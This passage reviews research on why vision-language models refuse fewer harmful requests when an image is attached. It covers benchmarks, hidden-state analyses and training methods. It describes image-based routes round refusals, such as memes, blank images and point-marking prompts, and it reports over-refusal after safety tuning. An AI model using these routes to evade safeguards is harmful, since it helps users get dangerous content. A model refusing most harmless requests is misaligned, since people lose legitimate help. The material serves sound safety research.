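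Mistral keeps a higher share of its refusals, but this is a weak reason to choose it. The higher share comes mostly from a low starting rate, and the finished model still answers more than four in five of the harmful requests. Mistral may keep a higher share because it refuses only the most blatant requests, which a model might also be more likely to refuse with an image attached. Neither study tested this explanation.

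The type of picture affects how much refusal rates fall more than it affects how the models rank. In the meme study, five of the models received 514 requests with four kinds of picture. Their average refusal rate was 54.6% with no image, 39.7% with harmful text drawn as an image, 33.2% with a computer-generated scene, 31.3% with a scene that included text, and 26.3% with a meme. Among the three larger models, InternVL2.5 8B kept the largest share of its refusals with every kind of picture, followed by Qwen2.5-VL 7B and then the Vicuna version of LLaVA-1.6.

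Some models also refused more often when the user first asked them to describe the meme and made the harmful request only afterwards. Qwen2.5-VL 7B refused 61.1% of the requests in this condition, up from 39.1% when the meme and request arrived together. LLaVA-1.5 7B went from 9.6% to 18.6%, but the 7B Vicuna version of LLaVA-1.6 did not improve.

### Larger backbones in the same family

The 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5 also show whether a larger backbone keeps more of its refusals when an image is attached. Liu, Shang and colleagues tested both on VLSafe, which pairs 1,110 malicious requests with harmless photographs. The requests make sense without the photographs, so the text alone contains the full harmful meaning. They also tested ShareGPT4V, another assistant with a Vicuna backbone. The table gives unsafe-response rates. Its last column is the share of safe answers with the original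 photograph divided by the share with the request alone.

| Model | Query alone | Query and caption | Original photograph | Blank image | Safe answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 1.91% | 5.52% | 61.53% | 56.87% | 39% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.68% | 1.25% | 31.80% | 38.51% | 69% |
| ShareGPT4V | 4.13% | 5.32% | 57.09% | 52.36% | 45% |

The two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 are almost equally safe on text-only prompts, but their unsafe-response rates differ by about 30 percentage points when an image is attached. The rate rose by a larger multiple in the 13B model, but only because that model's text-only rate was so low.

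The photograph's content seems to matter little in this test. In the 7B model, a blank image raised the unsafe-response rate nearly as much as the original photograph did, and in the 13B model it raised the rate more. A written caption, which gives the model some of the same information, raised the rate by less than 4 points in either model.

Larger Vicuna models also lost a smaller share of their refusals in other tests. The 13B versions of both LLaVA generations refused no more often than the 7B versions on text, but they kept a larger share of their refusals with memes. In *SafeMT*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models 2,000 harmful questions with images. LLaVA-NeXT with a Vicuna backbone answered unsafely 41.4% of the time at 7B and 29.7% at 13B.

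*GuardAlign* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller difference for LLaVA-1.5 on the harmful requests in SPA-VL, another image-and-text test. The 7B model gave unsafe responses to 46.0% of the requests and the 13B model to 40.8%. These percentages fit a test of 265 requests, in which case the gap would be only 14 answers, well within random error.

Model size is a less reliable predictor of refusals outside the Vicuna models. With memes attached, Qwen2.5-VL kept 28% of its refusals at 3B, 52% at 7B and 88% at 32B. But in *SafeMT*, the 72B version gave unsafe answers slightly more often than the 7B version (21.8% against 20.8%), and Gemma 3 was no safer at 27B than at 4B. InternVL2.5 kept 87% of its refusals with memes at 2B but only 71% at 8B. Developers may change the post-training along with the size, so these families are less controlled tests of size than LLaVA-1.5.

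### Llama 3 backbones

Zhu, Dai and colleagues also tested how much the image itself contributes to unsafe answers. They replaced each picture in MM-SafetyBench with a detailed description written by another vision-language model and asked the models to answer the same questions from the description. Every open model they compared gave safer answers from the descriptions than from the images, except Llama 3.2 90B Vision. That model also had the lowest unsafe-response rate of all 17 models on the 2,000 image questions, at 10.7%.

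Llama 3.2's cross-attention design lets developers add vision without changing the language model's weights, but that alone does not explain the exception or protect refusals once an image is attached. The 11B version has the same design, yet it was safer with descriptions than with images, like the other models, and *MMAligner* found that it lost 27 points. Also, the 90B result covers all safe answers, not just refusals, so the model could have refused less often with images and given harmless answers instead.

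In *GuardAlign*, LLaVA-NeXT-8B, whose backbone is Llama 3 8B Instruct, gave unsafe answers to 23.0% of the SPA-VL requests. That is half the rate of LLaVA-1.5 7B, whose backbone is Vicuna, although the LLaVA developers also changed the training between the two models. Llama 3.2 Vision 11B gave unsafe answers to 7.2%. Since its backbone comes from nearly the same generation of Llama as LLaVA-NeXT-8B's, much of the difference between their rates probably comes from what Meta did after choosing the backbone.

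The list of backbones in *SafeMT* is unreliable for a similar comparison. It gives Vicuna as the backbone of InternVL3, but the entries must be wrong, because they also give a size of 13B for the 78B version. Relying on them would make Vicuna look surprisingly safe, since InternVL3's unsafe-response rates of 13.3% and 12.7% were among the lowest.

### Newer models that refuse as often with an image

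Some models released since Qwen2.5-VL lose almost no refusals when an image is attached. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* kept the full harmful request in the text and added a harmful picture. The refusal rates of Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-8B stayed within about a point of their rates on text alone, while Gemma 4 31B's rose from 94.5% to 99.5%. Refusal rates fell most for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, by about 14 points, and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, from 79.2% to 67.8%.

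Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 85% of its refusals in this test, compared with 61% in *MMAligner*'s main results and 52% with memes. Some of the difference may come from where the harmful content appears. When the team replaced the harmful text with a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity shown in the picture, the model refused 62.1% of the time, or 68% of its text-only rate. Keeping a high share of refusals can therefore depend on the user stating the harmful request in the text.

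The study concludes that refusals depend mainly on the text, not the image. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* disputes this based on its results for harmless requests. Many models refuse some of these requests even without an image, so the refusal rate can rise or fall when one is attached.

| Model | Harmful refused, text | Harmful refused, blank image | Harmless refused, text | Harmless refused, blank image |
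|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, filtered data | 61.8% | 29.3% | 20.9% | 4.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, safety data added | 87.2% | 95.4% | 56.8% | 71.9% |
| Pixtral 12B | 48.2% | 23.8% | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.9% | 92.5% | 4.5% | 15.6% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.4% | 89.6% | 31.5% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 96.9% | 98.5% | 50.3% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 97.5% | 93.4% | 50.8% | 27.8% |

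The blank image raised Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct's refusals of harmless requests by 27 points but barely changed its refusals of harmful ones. The model already refused nearly every harmful request, so that rate had little room to rise and could not be used to measure the model's increased tendency to refuse.

Both LLaVA-1.5 models in the table started from Vicuna 7B, but only one was trained on image-and-text examples of refusals. The blank image halved one model's refusal rate and raised the other's. The Instruct and Thinking versions of Qwen3-VL-8B have nearly identical refusal rates on text, but adding the image made Instruct refuse more often and Thinking less often. A developer could not have predicted from the backbone or the finished model's text refusals whether an image would raise or lower these models' refusal rates.

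The direction of the shift also seems to be a stable property of each model. The team repeated the test with one ordinary photograph and with twenty different ones, and the shifts correlated with those from the blank image at 0.97 and 0.93, respectively, across the 22 model settings.

### Requests that need the picture

Even the strongest recent results weaken when a request is harmful only in combination with its image. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* includes 659 such requests, adapted from the VLSU dataset. In one, the user shows a room and asks which area someone could use to inject drugs without staff noticing. The study also includes 14,578 questions that invite a social stereotype about people in a picture (BBQ-V) and 164 about causing physical harm, mostly involving a robot (Asimov-2.0).

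The models answered each question twice, once in words and once by marking a point or box on the picture. The table shows the share of questions they refused in each form.

| Model | VLSU, in words | BBQ-V, in words | Asimov-2.0, in words | VLSU, marking | BBQ-V, marking | Asimov-2.0, marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.6% | 88.9% | 86.0% | 74.1% | 40.9% | 39.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56.8% | 73.4% | 27.4% | 7.7% | 5.3% | 3.7% |
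| Molmo2-8B | 45.3% | 42.3% | 39.6% | 1.6% | 21.8% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.0% | 88.8% | 45.7% | 9.7% | 15.0% | 4.9% |
| VisionReasoner-7B | 41.0% | 86.1% | 20.1% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 3.0% |

Qwen3-VL-8B refused about 98% of harmful requests that the user wrote out in full beside a picture. It refused 78% of the VLSU requests and fewer than half of the Asimov-2.0 requests, where the harm depends on the picture. The study has no text-only condition, so it can't show what share of the backbone's refusals remains when an image is attached, and the lower rates could partly reflect subtler requests. But the results show that a model can refuse almost every explicit request and still miss many that depend on the picture.

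Asking models to mark the picture lowered refusals much further, although the image and the question's intent stayed the same. Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate on the VLSU requests fell from 78.0% to 9.7%. VisionReasoner-7B, which is based on Qwen2.5-VL, writes out its reasoning before marking the picture. On the stereotype questions, its reasoning supported refusing 64.5% of the time, but the model still marked someone or something in more than 99% of cases.

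## Why refusals are lost even from strongly aligned backbones

After Lee and colleagues trained Llama-2-chat on images, it gave about half as many safe answers to harmful text requests, and almost none when the requests came with a picture. Researchers explain these two drops differently.

The *weight-change explanation* covers the text step. Multimodal training updates the backbone's weights, including some that make it refuse, so the finished model refuses less even when the user sends only text.

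The *representation-shift explanation* applies to the image step, in which the weights stay the same. According to this explanation, the finished model can still refuse, but an image changes its internal state so that a harmful request no longer triggers the refusal.

### Changes in the middle layers

Llama-2-chat 7B processes text through 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Each layer produces a *hidden state* for every token and passes it to the next layer. A hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the token in the context of the text before it. The hidden state of the last token in the prompt matters most for refusals, because the model uses it to predict the first word of its answer.

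Lee and colleagues gave the same harmful questions to Llama-2-chat and to the vision-language model they had built from it. At each layer, they compared the last token's hidden states in the two models using cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = a·b ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. The similarity was close to 1 in the first few layers, about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, and about 0.2 in deeper layers. The team focused on layers 6 to 14 because earlier research on text models had identified them as "safety layers", which help a model recognize and decline malicious requests. Similarity in these layers was already fairly low early in training and continued to fall.

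This drop does not prove that the training damaged refusals. Each layer takes the previous layer's output as its input, so a change in layer 6 affects every later layer, even those whose weights stay the same. The team also used only harmful questions for this comparison, and harmless ones might have shown the same drop. Hidden states can also change a lot when a model becomes safer. After the team gave the vision-language model further safety training, it was much safer, and its hidden states in the higher layers had a similarity of about 0.7 with their earlier values.

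A second experiment tested the layers more directly. Lee and colleagues repeated the multimodal training with different parts of the backbone frozen.

| Frozen layers | Number of layers frozen | Unsafe answers, text | Unsafe answers, images | Over-refusal | Visual ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58.6% | 97.3% | 25.1% | 64.3% |
| 0–5 | 6 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 21.3% | 65.1% |
| 6–14 | 9 | 41.3% | 91.5% | 27.4% | 65.2% |
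| 15–31 | 17 | 61.6% | 97.9% | 26.1% | 48.3% |

The model became safer only when layers 6 to 14 were frozen. Freezing the last 17 layers did not help, so the benefit did not come simply from training fewer weights. Freezing layers 6 to 14 also made the model refuse only slightly more harmless requests, which suggests that it kept some ability to recognize harm and did not just become more cautious.

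Freezing these layers lowered the unsafe-response rate on text by 17 points, or by 13 if the correct figure for the unfrozen model is the 54.4% in the paper's main results. Either way, it prevented only roughly a third of the increase from Llama-2-chat's original 10.4%. The rest of the increase occurred even though the safety layers' weights never changed. Layers 0 to 5 were still training, which may have changed the input to the safety layers, or the later layers may have learned to turn the same hidden states into answers.

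Lee and colleagues also froze layers 6 to 14 in Vicuna. After training, its unsafe-response rate on text was 47.6%, compared with 58.7% without freezing, so freezing prevented about a quarter of the increase. They did not report freezing Vicuna's other layers, so this result does not show that layers 6 to 14 matter more than the others in that model.

The layer experiments therefore support a link between the middle layers and refusals but don't explain how it works, and Lee and colleagues call for further investigation. The two figures for the unfrozen Llama model differ by 4 points, so the small changes from freezing layers 15 to 31 could be noise, but the improvement from freezing layers 6 to 14 is less likely to be.

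Research on text models points to a similar part of the network. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) traces refusals to blocks of middle layers and to the feed-forward parts of layers, which process each token separately. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct distorted the internal structure behind refusals most in the middle-to-late layers. Neither result involves training on images, and the exact range of layers may differ between models.

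### Why training on images would affect these layers

The middle layers also handle much of the integration of images with text, according to Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) in *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*. When they made the image embeddings bypass five layers at a time in LLaVA-1.5 7B, the model's performance fell most around layer 8. Bypassing the first six layers left average performance above 90% of normal.

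The team then repeated the second stage of LLaVA-1.5's training but updated only layers 6 to 16 of the backbone. This version kept 98.9% of the fully trained model's average performance on 20 benchmarks. When the team updated all the other layers instead, the model kept 93.7%, although this meant training ten more layers.

Layers 6 to 16 include all of the safety layers in Lee's experiment, so training on images may need to change the part of the backbone that its refusals depend on. But Palacios and colleagues did not measure refusals, and two functions can share a layer without using the same weights. Lee's model with layers 6 to 14 frozen also scored as well on visual tests as the unfrozen one, so the overlap does not mean that a model must lose its refusals to learn to process images.

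The two studies got different results from freezing the later layers. Lee's model lost a quarter of its visual score when the team froze layers 15 to 31. Palacios's team froze layers 17 to 31 and the first six, and its model's score barely fell. The studies used different backbones, which may explain some of the difference. Lee's visual tests also required exact answers, so a model that interpreted the pictures correctly but had not learned the expected answer format would have scored badly.

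### How an image can shift the internal state

Liu, Shang and colleagues proposed the representation-shift explanation in 2024, using three Vicuna-based models. They plotted the last token's hidden state in two dimensions for prompts with and without images, and the two kinds of prompt formed separate groups. Prompts with blank images or images obscured by random noise were grouped with those containing ordinary photographs, so the presence of an image seemed to matter more than its content.

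Vicuna learned to refuse from text alone. If an image moves the hidden state outside the region that text prompts produce, what Vicuna learned may no longer apply. Liu and colleagues describe the shift as

state with image = ideal state + α × (state with blank image − state with text alone)

The ideal state would contain the image's information but stay in the region where the backbone learned to refuse. The coefficient α ranges from 0 (no harmful shift) to 1 (a severe shift).

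Separate groups in a plot are weak evidence for this account, because any model that uses pictures must represent prompts with pictures differently from text-only ones. Stronger evidence is that reversing the estimated shift restored most of the safe answers, though this experiment covered only Vicuna-based models.

*MMAligner* made the explanation more precise by measuring where a hidden state lies relative to the states that lead to refusals. The team first averaged the hidden states of harmless text requests, then averaged those of harmful text requests that the model refused. The difference between the two averages gives the *refusal direction*. Dividing it by its length gives d, a direction of length 1. The projection of a request x on this direction is

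s(x) = (h(x) − m)·d

where h(x) is the last token's hidden state at a chosen layer and m is the average state for harmless requests. The *refusal boundary* is the value of s(x) above which the model tends to refuse.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers. If harmless requests averaged (1, 2) and refused ones (4, 6), the difference would be (3, 4), which has length 5, so d would be (0.6, 0.8). A harmful text request with the state (3, 5) would differ from the harmless average by (2, 3), so its projection would be 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. With the boundary at 3, the model would probably refuse. If adding a picture changed the state to (2, 2.5), the projection would fall to 1.0, and the model would probably answer, even though the boundary had not moved.

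### Testing the refusal direction

*MMAligner* tested whether the direction causes refusals by changing the hidden states of harmless requests with images. It first estimated the boundary by moving the states of 20 harmless inputs along the refusal direction until the model refused, and taking the median distance. It then moved the states of 50 harmless inputs by this distance, once along the refusal direction and once at right angles to it. In the two-number example, a move at right angles would change the state but leave its projection the same.

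The push along the refusal direction made the models refuse 68–92% of these harmless inputs, while the equal push at right angles to it made them refuse 0–18%. Refusals therefore depended on the direction of the push, not just its size.

The large gap between the two directions shows that a finished vision-language model can still turn movement along a direction found from text into a refusal when an image is present. The 68–92% range does not measure how strong the refusal mechanism is, because the team chose the size of the push to match the median distance, which should have made each model refuse roughly half the time.

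*MMAligner* describes this as the survival of safety mechanisms learned on text, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. The team tested only finished models and derived each direction from that model's own text refusals, so multimodal training could have weakened the mechanism before they measured it. The boundary did not carry over from text to images the way the direction did. The two types of input required pushes of different sizes, so the team estimated a separate boundary for each.

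### Vicuna, Mistral, Qwen and Llama backbones

The team also calculated how many harmful requests fell inside the refusal boundary. The table shows these results together with those of the push experiment.

| Model | Backbone | Harmless inputs refused, push along direction | Harmless inputs refused, push at right angles | Harmful requests inside boundary, text | Harmful requests inside boundary, with image |
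|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Vicuna | 78% | 4% | 31.9% | 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Mistral | 68% | 18% | 31.8% | almost none |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen2.5 | 92% | 0% | 91.6% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | Llama 3.1 | 82% | 0% | 89.0% | 51.9% |

Adding an image moved requests outside the boundary in all four models, but the share inside to begin with varied widely. With text alone, about nine in ten harmful requests were inside the boundary for Qwen and Llama, and roughly half of those stayed inside when an image was added. For the Vicuna and Mistral models, fewer than a third were inside with text alone, and virtually none of those stayed inside with an image.

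The boundary predicts refusals only approximately. Qwen refused 82% of the text requests, a smaller share than fell inside its boundary, while the Vicuna model refused a larger share than fell inside its own. The team attributes the low share of text requests inside the boundary for the two LLaVA models partly to a cautious estimate of the boundary, which can leave some refused requests just outside.

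As the team increased the push along the refusal direction, Mistral's refusal rate levelled off below those of the other three models. The paper attributes this to Mistral's weaker safety alignment, which it says puts the boundary further away, so a larger push is needed.

Weak alignment is a plausible explanation, because Mistral 7B Instruct refused only a third of unsafe requests in the comparison by Xie and colleagues. But a more distant refusal boundary does not fully explain the result, because a large enough push should then eventually produce as many refusals as in the other models. The lower plateau could mean that this direction captures only part of what makes the Mistral model refuse. Its 18% refusal rate after the push at right angles to this direction also suggests that its refusals depend less on a single direction, although each test had only 50 inputs.

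### Some models separate refusals more cleanly

A study from August 2026 found a similar difference between other model families. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, asked three models ordinary questions about pictures, with and without an instruction to be cautious and decline when uncertain. They then compared the hidden states of questions that each model answered with those of questions it declined, using the projection

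R(h) = h·r ÷ ‖r‖

where r is the average state for declined questions minus the average for answered ones. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the two groups separated clearly from the middle layers onward. The separation was smaller but consistent in the Vicuna version of LLaVA-1.6 7B. In Phi-3-Vision, a Microsoft model, the groups largely overlapped in every layer.

Under the cautious instruction, Phi-3-Vision still declined 44% of the questions from VQAv2, a standard collection of questions about photographs, compared with 32% for Qwen and 13% for LLaVA. A model can therefore decline many questions even if no single direction cleanly separates them from those it answers.

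Gupta and Chakraborty's study has limited bearing on harmful requests, because its questions were harmless and the models declined out of caution about the picture. In text models, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that refusals for reasons other than safety involve additional directions. Gupta and Chakraborty may have measured some of these instead of the direction involved in refusing harmful requests.

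Phi-3-Vision had an unsafe-response rate of 85.5% on harmful text in Lee's tests, the highest of the four released models the team evaluated. The overlap in its hidden states might be related, but one model is not enough to establish that. The three families differ in multimodal training as well as backbone, so the differences in separation may not come from the original language models.

### How general is the image shift?

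The broadest test of the shift comes from Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*. The July 2026 study examined three layers in each of five models: LLaVA-1.5 7B and 13B, Qwen2-VL-2B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Pixtral 12B. The team used requests that each finished model refused as text, then measured how the hidden state changed when they added an image:

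shift = hidden state with image − hidden state with text alone

They averaged the shifts for each model and layer, and in all 15 combinations, every request moved to the same side as the average. Harmless images and images from known attacks moved the state in similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.75 and 0.99. In the layer of LLaVA-1.5 7B that they studied most closely, the attack images moved the state further than the harmless ones did. This supports the earlier finding that the presence of an image causes much of the shift, while its content can affect the shift's size.

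The team then reversed the average shift and compared the effect with that of an equally large change in a random direction. In the middle layer of LLaVA-1.5 7B, the reversal raised refusals from 10 to 39 out of 63, while the random change left them at 10. The reversal increased refusals more than the random change in 13 of the 15 combinations, or in 11 after correcting for the number of tests. The reversal had more effect in later layers than in early ones.

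The shift therefore contributes to lost refusals in several model families, but reversing it did not restore every refusal. In the LLaVA example, the model still did not refuse 24 of the 63 requests. The single average direction may miss changes that are specific to a request or happen in other layers.

The measured size of the effect also depends heavily on how refusals are judged. Yin and colleagues first searched for refusal phrases at the start of each answer, and by this measure the models refused 11–32% of the image requests before any correction. A language model used as a judge put the rate at 81–95%, because it also counted softer refusals and deflections. Reversing the shift raised the refusal rate by an average of 41 points according to phrase matching and 8 points according to the language model. By both measures, refusals were more common after the reversal than after the random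 change in most cases, so there is stronger evidence that the effect exists than for any particular size.

The average shift also pointed partly in the direction from refused to answered text requests. The mean cosine similarity was 0.35, so the component along that direction was about a third of the shift's length. This fits *MMAligner*'s claim that images move harmful requests away from refusal. Most of the shift pointed in other directions, perhaps because it also carried information about the image.

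The shifts found in LLaVA-1.5 13B and Pixtral 12B did not restore refusals when each was applied to the other model. The two directions were almost at right angles, although both models use hidden states of 5,120 numbers. This does not refute the general explanation, because separately trained language models can store the same kind of information in different directions. Researchers therefore need to find the shift again for each model.

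### Images do not always weaken refusals

Some newer models are exceptions to the pattern of lost refusals. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, five of the ten models refused more than 90% of directly worded harmful requests under every image condition, and Qwen3-VL-2B became stricter when given an image. An image may still shift these models' hidden states, but the shift does not necessarily move a request out of the region where the model refuses, and it can move the request further into that region.

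Qwen2.5-VL-7B did refuse less with harmful images, and the images may also have made requests look like ordinary tasks of describing or explaining what they showed. In about half of the cases where an image turned a refusal into an answer, the model mentioned the image before complying. Harmful pictures alone rarely triggered refusals in the study, while pictures with harmful text drawn in them did so in 10–60% of cases. This would be expected if the models learned to refuse mainly from words.

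A language model processes its input from left to right, so an image placed after a request cannot alter the hidden states of the request's tokens. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* found that an image placed there still changed the refusal rate. In three of five models, the image had changed the internal refusal signal before the answer began. In the one model tested more closely, the hidden state of the last input token accounted for about half of the change in refusal rate. The image can therefore affect the decision to refuse without changing how the model first represents the request. The study's claims do not cover the usual LLaVA format, in which the image comes first.

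### The two explanations add up

The weight-change and representation-shift explanations mostly describe different losses, one in each step, and a refusal has to survive both.

Lee's freezing experiment is consistent with this division. Freezing the middle layers (6 to 14) reduced the rate of unsafe answers by 13 to 17 points for text requests, but by only about 5 or 6 points for image requests. The model still answered 91.5% of the image requests unsafely, so preserving these layers' weights did not prevent most of the failures with images. The unsafe rates on the image tests were so close to 100% that they may have hidden part of the benefit.

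The balance between the two losses varies by model. In *MMAligner*'s results, about two thirds of the harmful requests were already outside the Vicuna-based model's boundary as text alone, so the image shift can explain only the remaining third. Vicuna itself may never have refused some of those two thirds. For Qwen2.5-VL, only 8% were outside as text alone, and another 49% moved out when the request included an image. The image shift was therefore the larger problem for the finished Qwen model on these requests.

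Llama 3.2 Vision could be a particularly clear case because its cross-attention design allowed Meta to leave the language model's weights unchanged. If Meta did so, the weight-change explanation would not apply to the model's text refusals. The drop in the share of harmful requests inside the boundary, from 89.0% to 51.9%, would then come entirely from adding the image and the layers that process it.

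The explanations are not fully independent, because training also determines how a model responds to images. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, a blank image had opposite effects on two LLaVA-1.5 models with the same Vicuna backbone but different safety training.

No known study has tracked a refusal direction from a language backbone through multimodal training and measured it with images attached. Such a test could show whether the training weakens the direction, moves the boundary between refusing and answering, or changes where requests fall relative to that boundary. Llama-2-chat would be a good candidate because Lee's team saved a version of its vision-language model every 400 updates.

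## Training choices that keep or restore the backbone's refusals

Developers can try to preserve a backbone's refusals during multimodal training, or they can train new refusals into the finished assistant. When the original refusals are preserved, assistants built on different backbones inherit the differences in what those backbones refuse. Training new refusals can mask these differences, so the choice of backbone may matter less.

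### Freezing the language model

If developers freeze the backbone, train only the adapter and keep the same conversation format, the vision-language model retains 100% of the backbone's refusals on text requests, and any loss comes from the image step. Differences between backbones therefore carry over in full on text. On the text requests that Xie and colleagues collected, an assistant built this way on Llama 3 8B Instruct would refuse 78%, and one built on Mistral 7B Instruct would refuse 33%.

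The drawback of freezing the backbone has been weaker vision. Two early assistants with frozen backbones, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, scored 34.0% and 27.6% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with pictures. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) froze a much larger language model, the 743-billion-parameter GLM-5.2, and trained an adapter of about 50 million parameters for it. The combined model scored 71.4% on MMMU, but much of that came from general knowledge, since it scored 63.6% without the pictures. The pictures raised its score from 42.3% to 56.8% on the harder MMMU-Pro, but added less than 2 points on tasks that compare several images. Freezing is a realistic option again for large backbones, at least for questions about a single picture.

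Freezing the language model's weights doesn't guarantee that it behaves the same way once an image is attached. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, the adapter was trained on answers without written-out reasoning, and it stopped the language model from reasoning before it answered, as it usually does. Further training of the adapter alone restored the reasoning. An adapter trained on answers that almost never refuse might suppress refusals in the same way, but the paper's main tests, MMMU-Pro and BLINK, wouldn't show this because they contain no harmful requests.

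Meta froze the language weights in its Llama 3 vision experiments. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, it first trained the image encoder and cross-attention adapter with the pre-trained language model frozen. It then swapped in the instruction-tuned weights, froze those "to maintain text-only performance", and continued training the encoder and adapter on conversations about images. Meta also applied DPO to the vision adapters. The paper's account of vision training describes filters for sexual and violent images but no examples that teach the model to refuse requests with images.

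Those models were still under development. Meta's model card for the released Llama 3.2 90B Vision, as cited in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, describes further supervised training, reinforcement learning from human feedback and many synthetic examples meant to protect against jailbreaks and adversarial images. If Meta also kept the language weights frozen during that stage, the later training could change only how the model responds to images.

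Training the adapter alone can also add refusals. *MMAligner* tested this on four already trained models, using 200 pairs of harmful requests and a matching set of harmless ones. The refusal rate for harmful requests with images rose from 25% to 60% in the Vicuna-based LLaVA-1.5, from 29% to 72% in the Mistral-based LLaVA-NeXT, from 37% to 82% in Qwen2.5-VL, and from 61% to 69% in Llama 3.2 Vision. Scores on MMBench, a general test of visual ability, fell by about 10%.

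The Vicuna result is less impressive than it looks, because a safety classifier rated 61% of that model's answers harmless both before and after the tuning. The refusal judge also counted cautions and vague replies as refusals, so the tuning may mostly have replaced some harmless answers with other harmless ones. In the Mistral-based model, the harmless share rose from 72% to 97%.

### Full training, LoRA and cleaned data

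Most developers update the language model. They can change all its weights or use LoRA, and they can remove harmful examples from the training data. Zong and colleagues tried each combination on LLaVA-1.5 and tested the models without images on XSTest's 200 harmful prompts.

| Training | 7B, not refused | 7B, retention | 13B, not refused | 13B, retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Vicuna itself) | 9.5% | – | 5.5% | – |
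| Full | 26.5% | 81% | 10.0% | 95% |
| LoRA | 31.0% | 76% | 14.5% | 90% |
| Full, flagged data removed | 22.5% | 86% | 6.5% | 99% |
| LoRA, flagged data removed | 21.5% | 87% | 10.5% | 95% |

On the original data, LoRA lost more refusals than full fine-tuning, even though it changes fewer parameters. The 4.5-point difference at 7B amounts to nine prompts and could be chance, but LoRA lost more refusals at both model sizes, and also on AdvBench, with and without the instruction to begin "Absolutely, here's". Zong's team suspects that LoRA learns more readily from a small number of examples, including harmful ones. The results on the cleaned data support this explanation, since neither method was consistently safer after the flagged examples were removed.

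Llama Guard flagged only 247 examples in LLaVA's training data, including sexual material, insults aimed at religions and jailbreak prompts. Removing them from the full training of the 7B model recovered only 4 of the 17 points lost. The model trained without them also refused about 17% of harmless prompts, up from 8.8%, so part of the gain was general caution. In Lee's experiment, which also filtered its data, Llama-2-chat still lost about half of its safe answers.

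Cleaning the data and avoiding LoRA on uncleaned data both keep the assistant somewhat closer to its backbone, so the choice of backbone should matter a little more. Zong's team ran these comparisons only on Vicuna, so they didn't test whether a gap between Vicuna and Llama-2-chat would widen. The gap between two sizes of Vicuna did widen, from 4 points between the 7B and 13B backbones to 16 points between the assistants after full training on cleaned data.

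### The same safety examples on two backbones

Zong's team also built VLGuard, a set of about 3,000 training examples based on 2,000 images. Each harmful image comes with one instruction and an answer explaining what is wrong with the image. Each harmless image comes with a harmless instruction, which the model should follow, and a harmful one, which it should refuse. GPT-4 wrote the instructions and answers. Developers can mix these examples into the multimodal training data or train the model on them afterwards.

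Lee and colleagues did both with Llama-2-chat and Vicuna. They also ran DPO on finished assistants built on Tulu 2 and Vicuna, using SPA-VL, a collection of better and worse answers to requests with images.

| Safety tuning | Backbone | Unsafe, text | Unsafe, images | Over-refusal | Visual ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Llama-2-chat | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% | 64.3% |
| None | Vicuna | 58.7% | 97.3% | 25.3% | 61.1% |
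| None | Tulu 2 | 64.7% | 95.4% | 14.4% | 65.3% |
| VLGuard mixed in | Llama-2-chat | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% | 64.1% |
| VLGuard mixed in | Vicuna | 51.1% | 8.0% | 27.8% | 60.9% |
| VLGuard afterwards | Llama-2-chat | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% | 42.3% |
| VLGuard afterwards | Vicuna | 1.0% | 1.1% | 92.8% | 39.9% |
| SPA-VL afterwards | Tulu 2 | 19.5% | 14.0% | 42.0% | 61.3% |
| SPA-VL afterwards | Vicuna | 33.9% | 21.3% | 57.0% | 57.2% |

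Mixing VLGuard into the training data nearly eliminated unsafe answers to requests with images but helped much less with text-only requests. On those, Llama-2-chat was still about 6 points safer than Vicuna, though part of that gap may be noise, since the paper gives conflicting figures for Llama-2-chat.

Adding VLGuard afterwards brought the assistants' unsafe-response rates on text to within 0.3 points of each other. The backbone still mattered on harmless requests, of which the Vicuna model refused 93% and the Llama-2-chat model 73%. Testing only harmful requests would miss this difference. At either rate, an assistant is close to useless for anyone whose harmless question contains an alarming word.

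Most of the drop in Llama-2-chat's average visual score comes from one of the three tests, MME, where its score fell from 61.2% to 2.0%. Its scores on the other two fell by only 3 to 5 points. MME questions have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A model that scores 2% has probably stopped giving answers in the expected form, perhaps because it refuses, so the low average doesn't mean that it can no longer interpret pictures.

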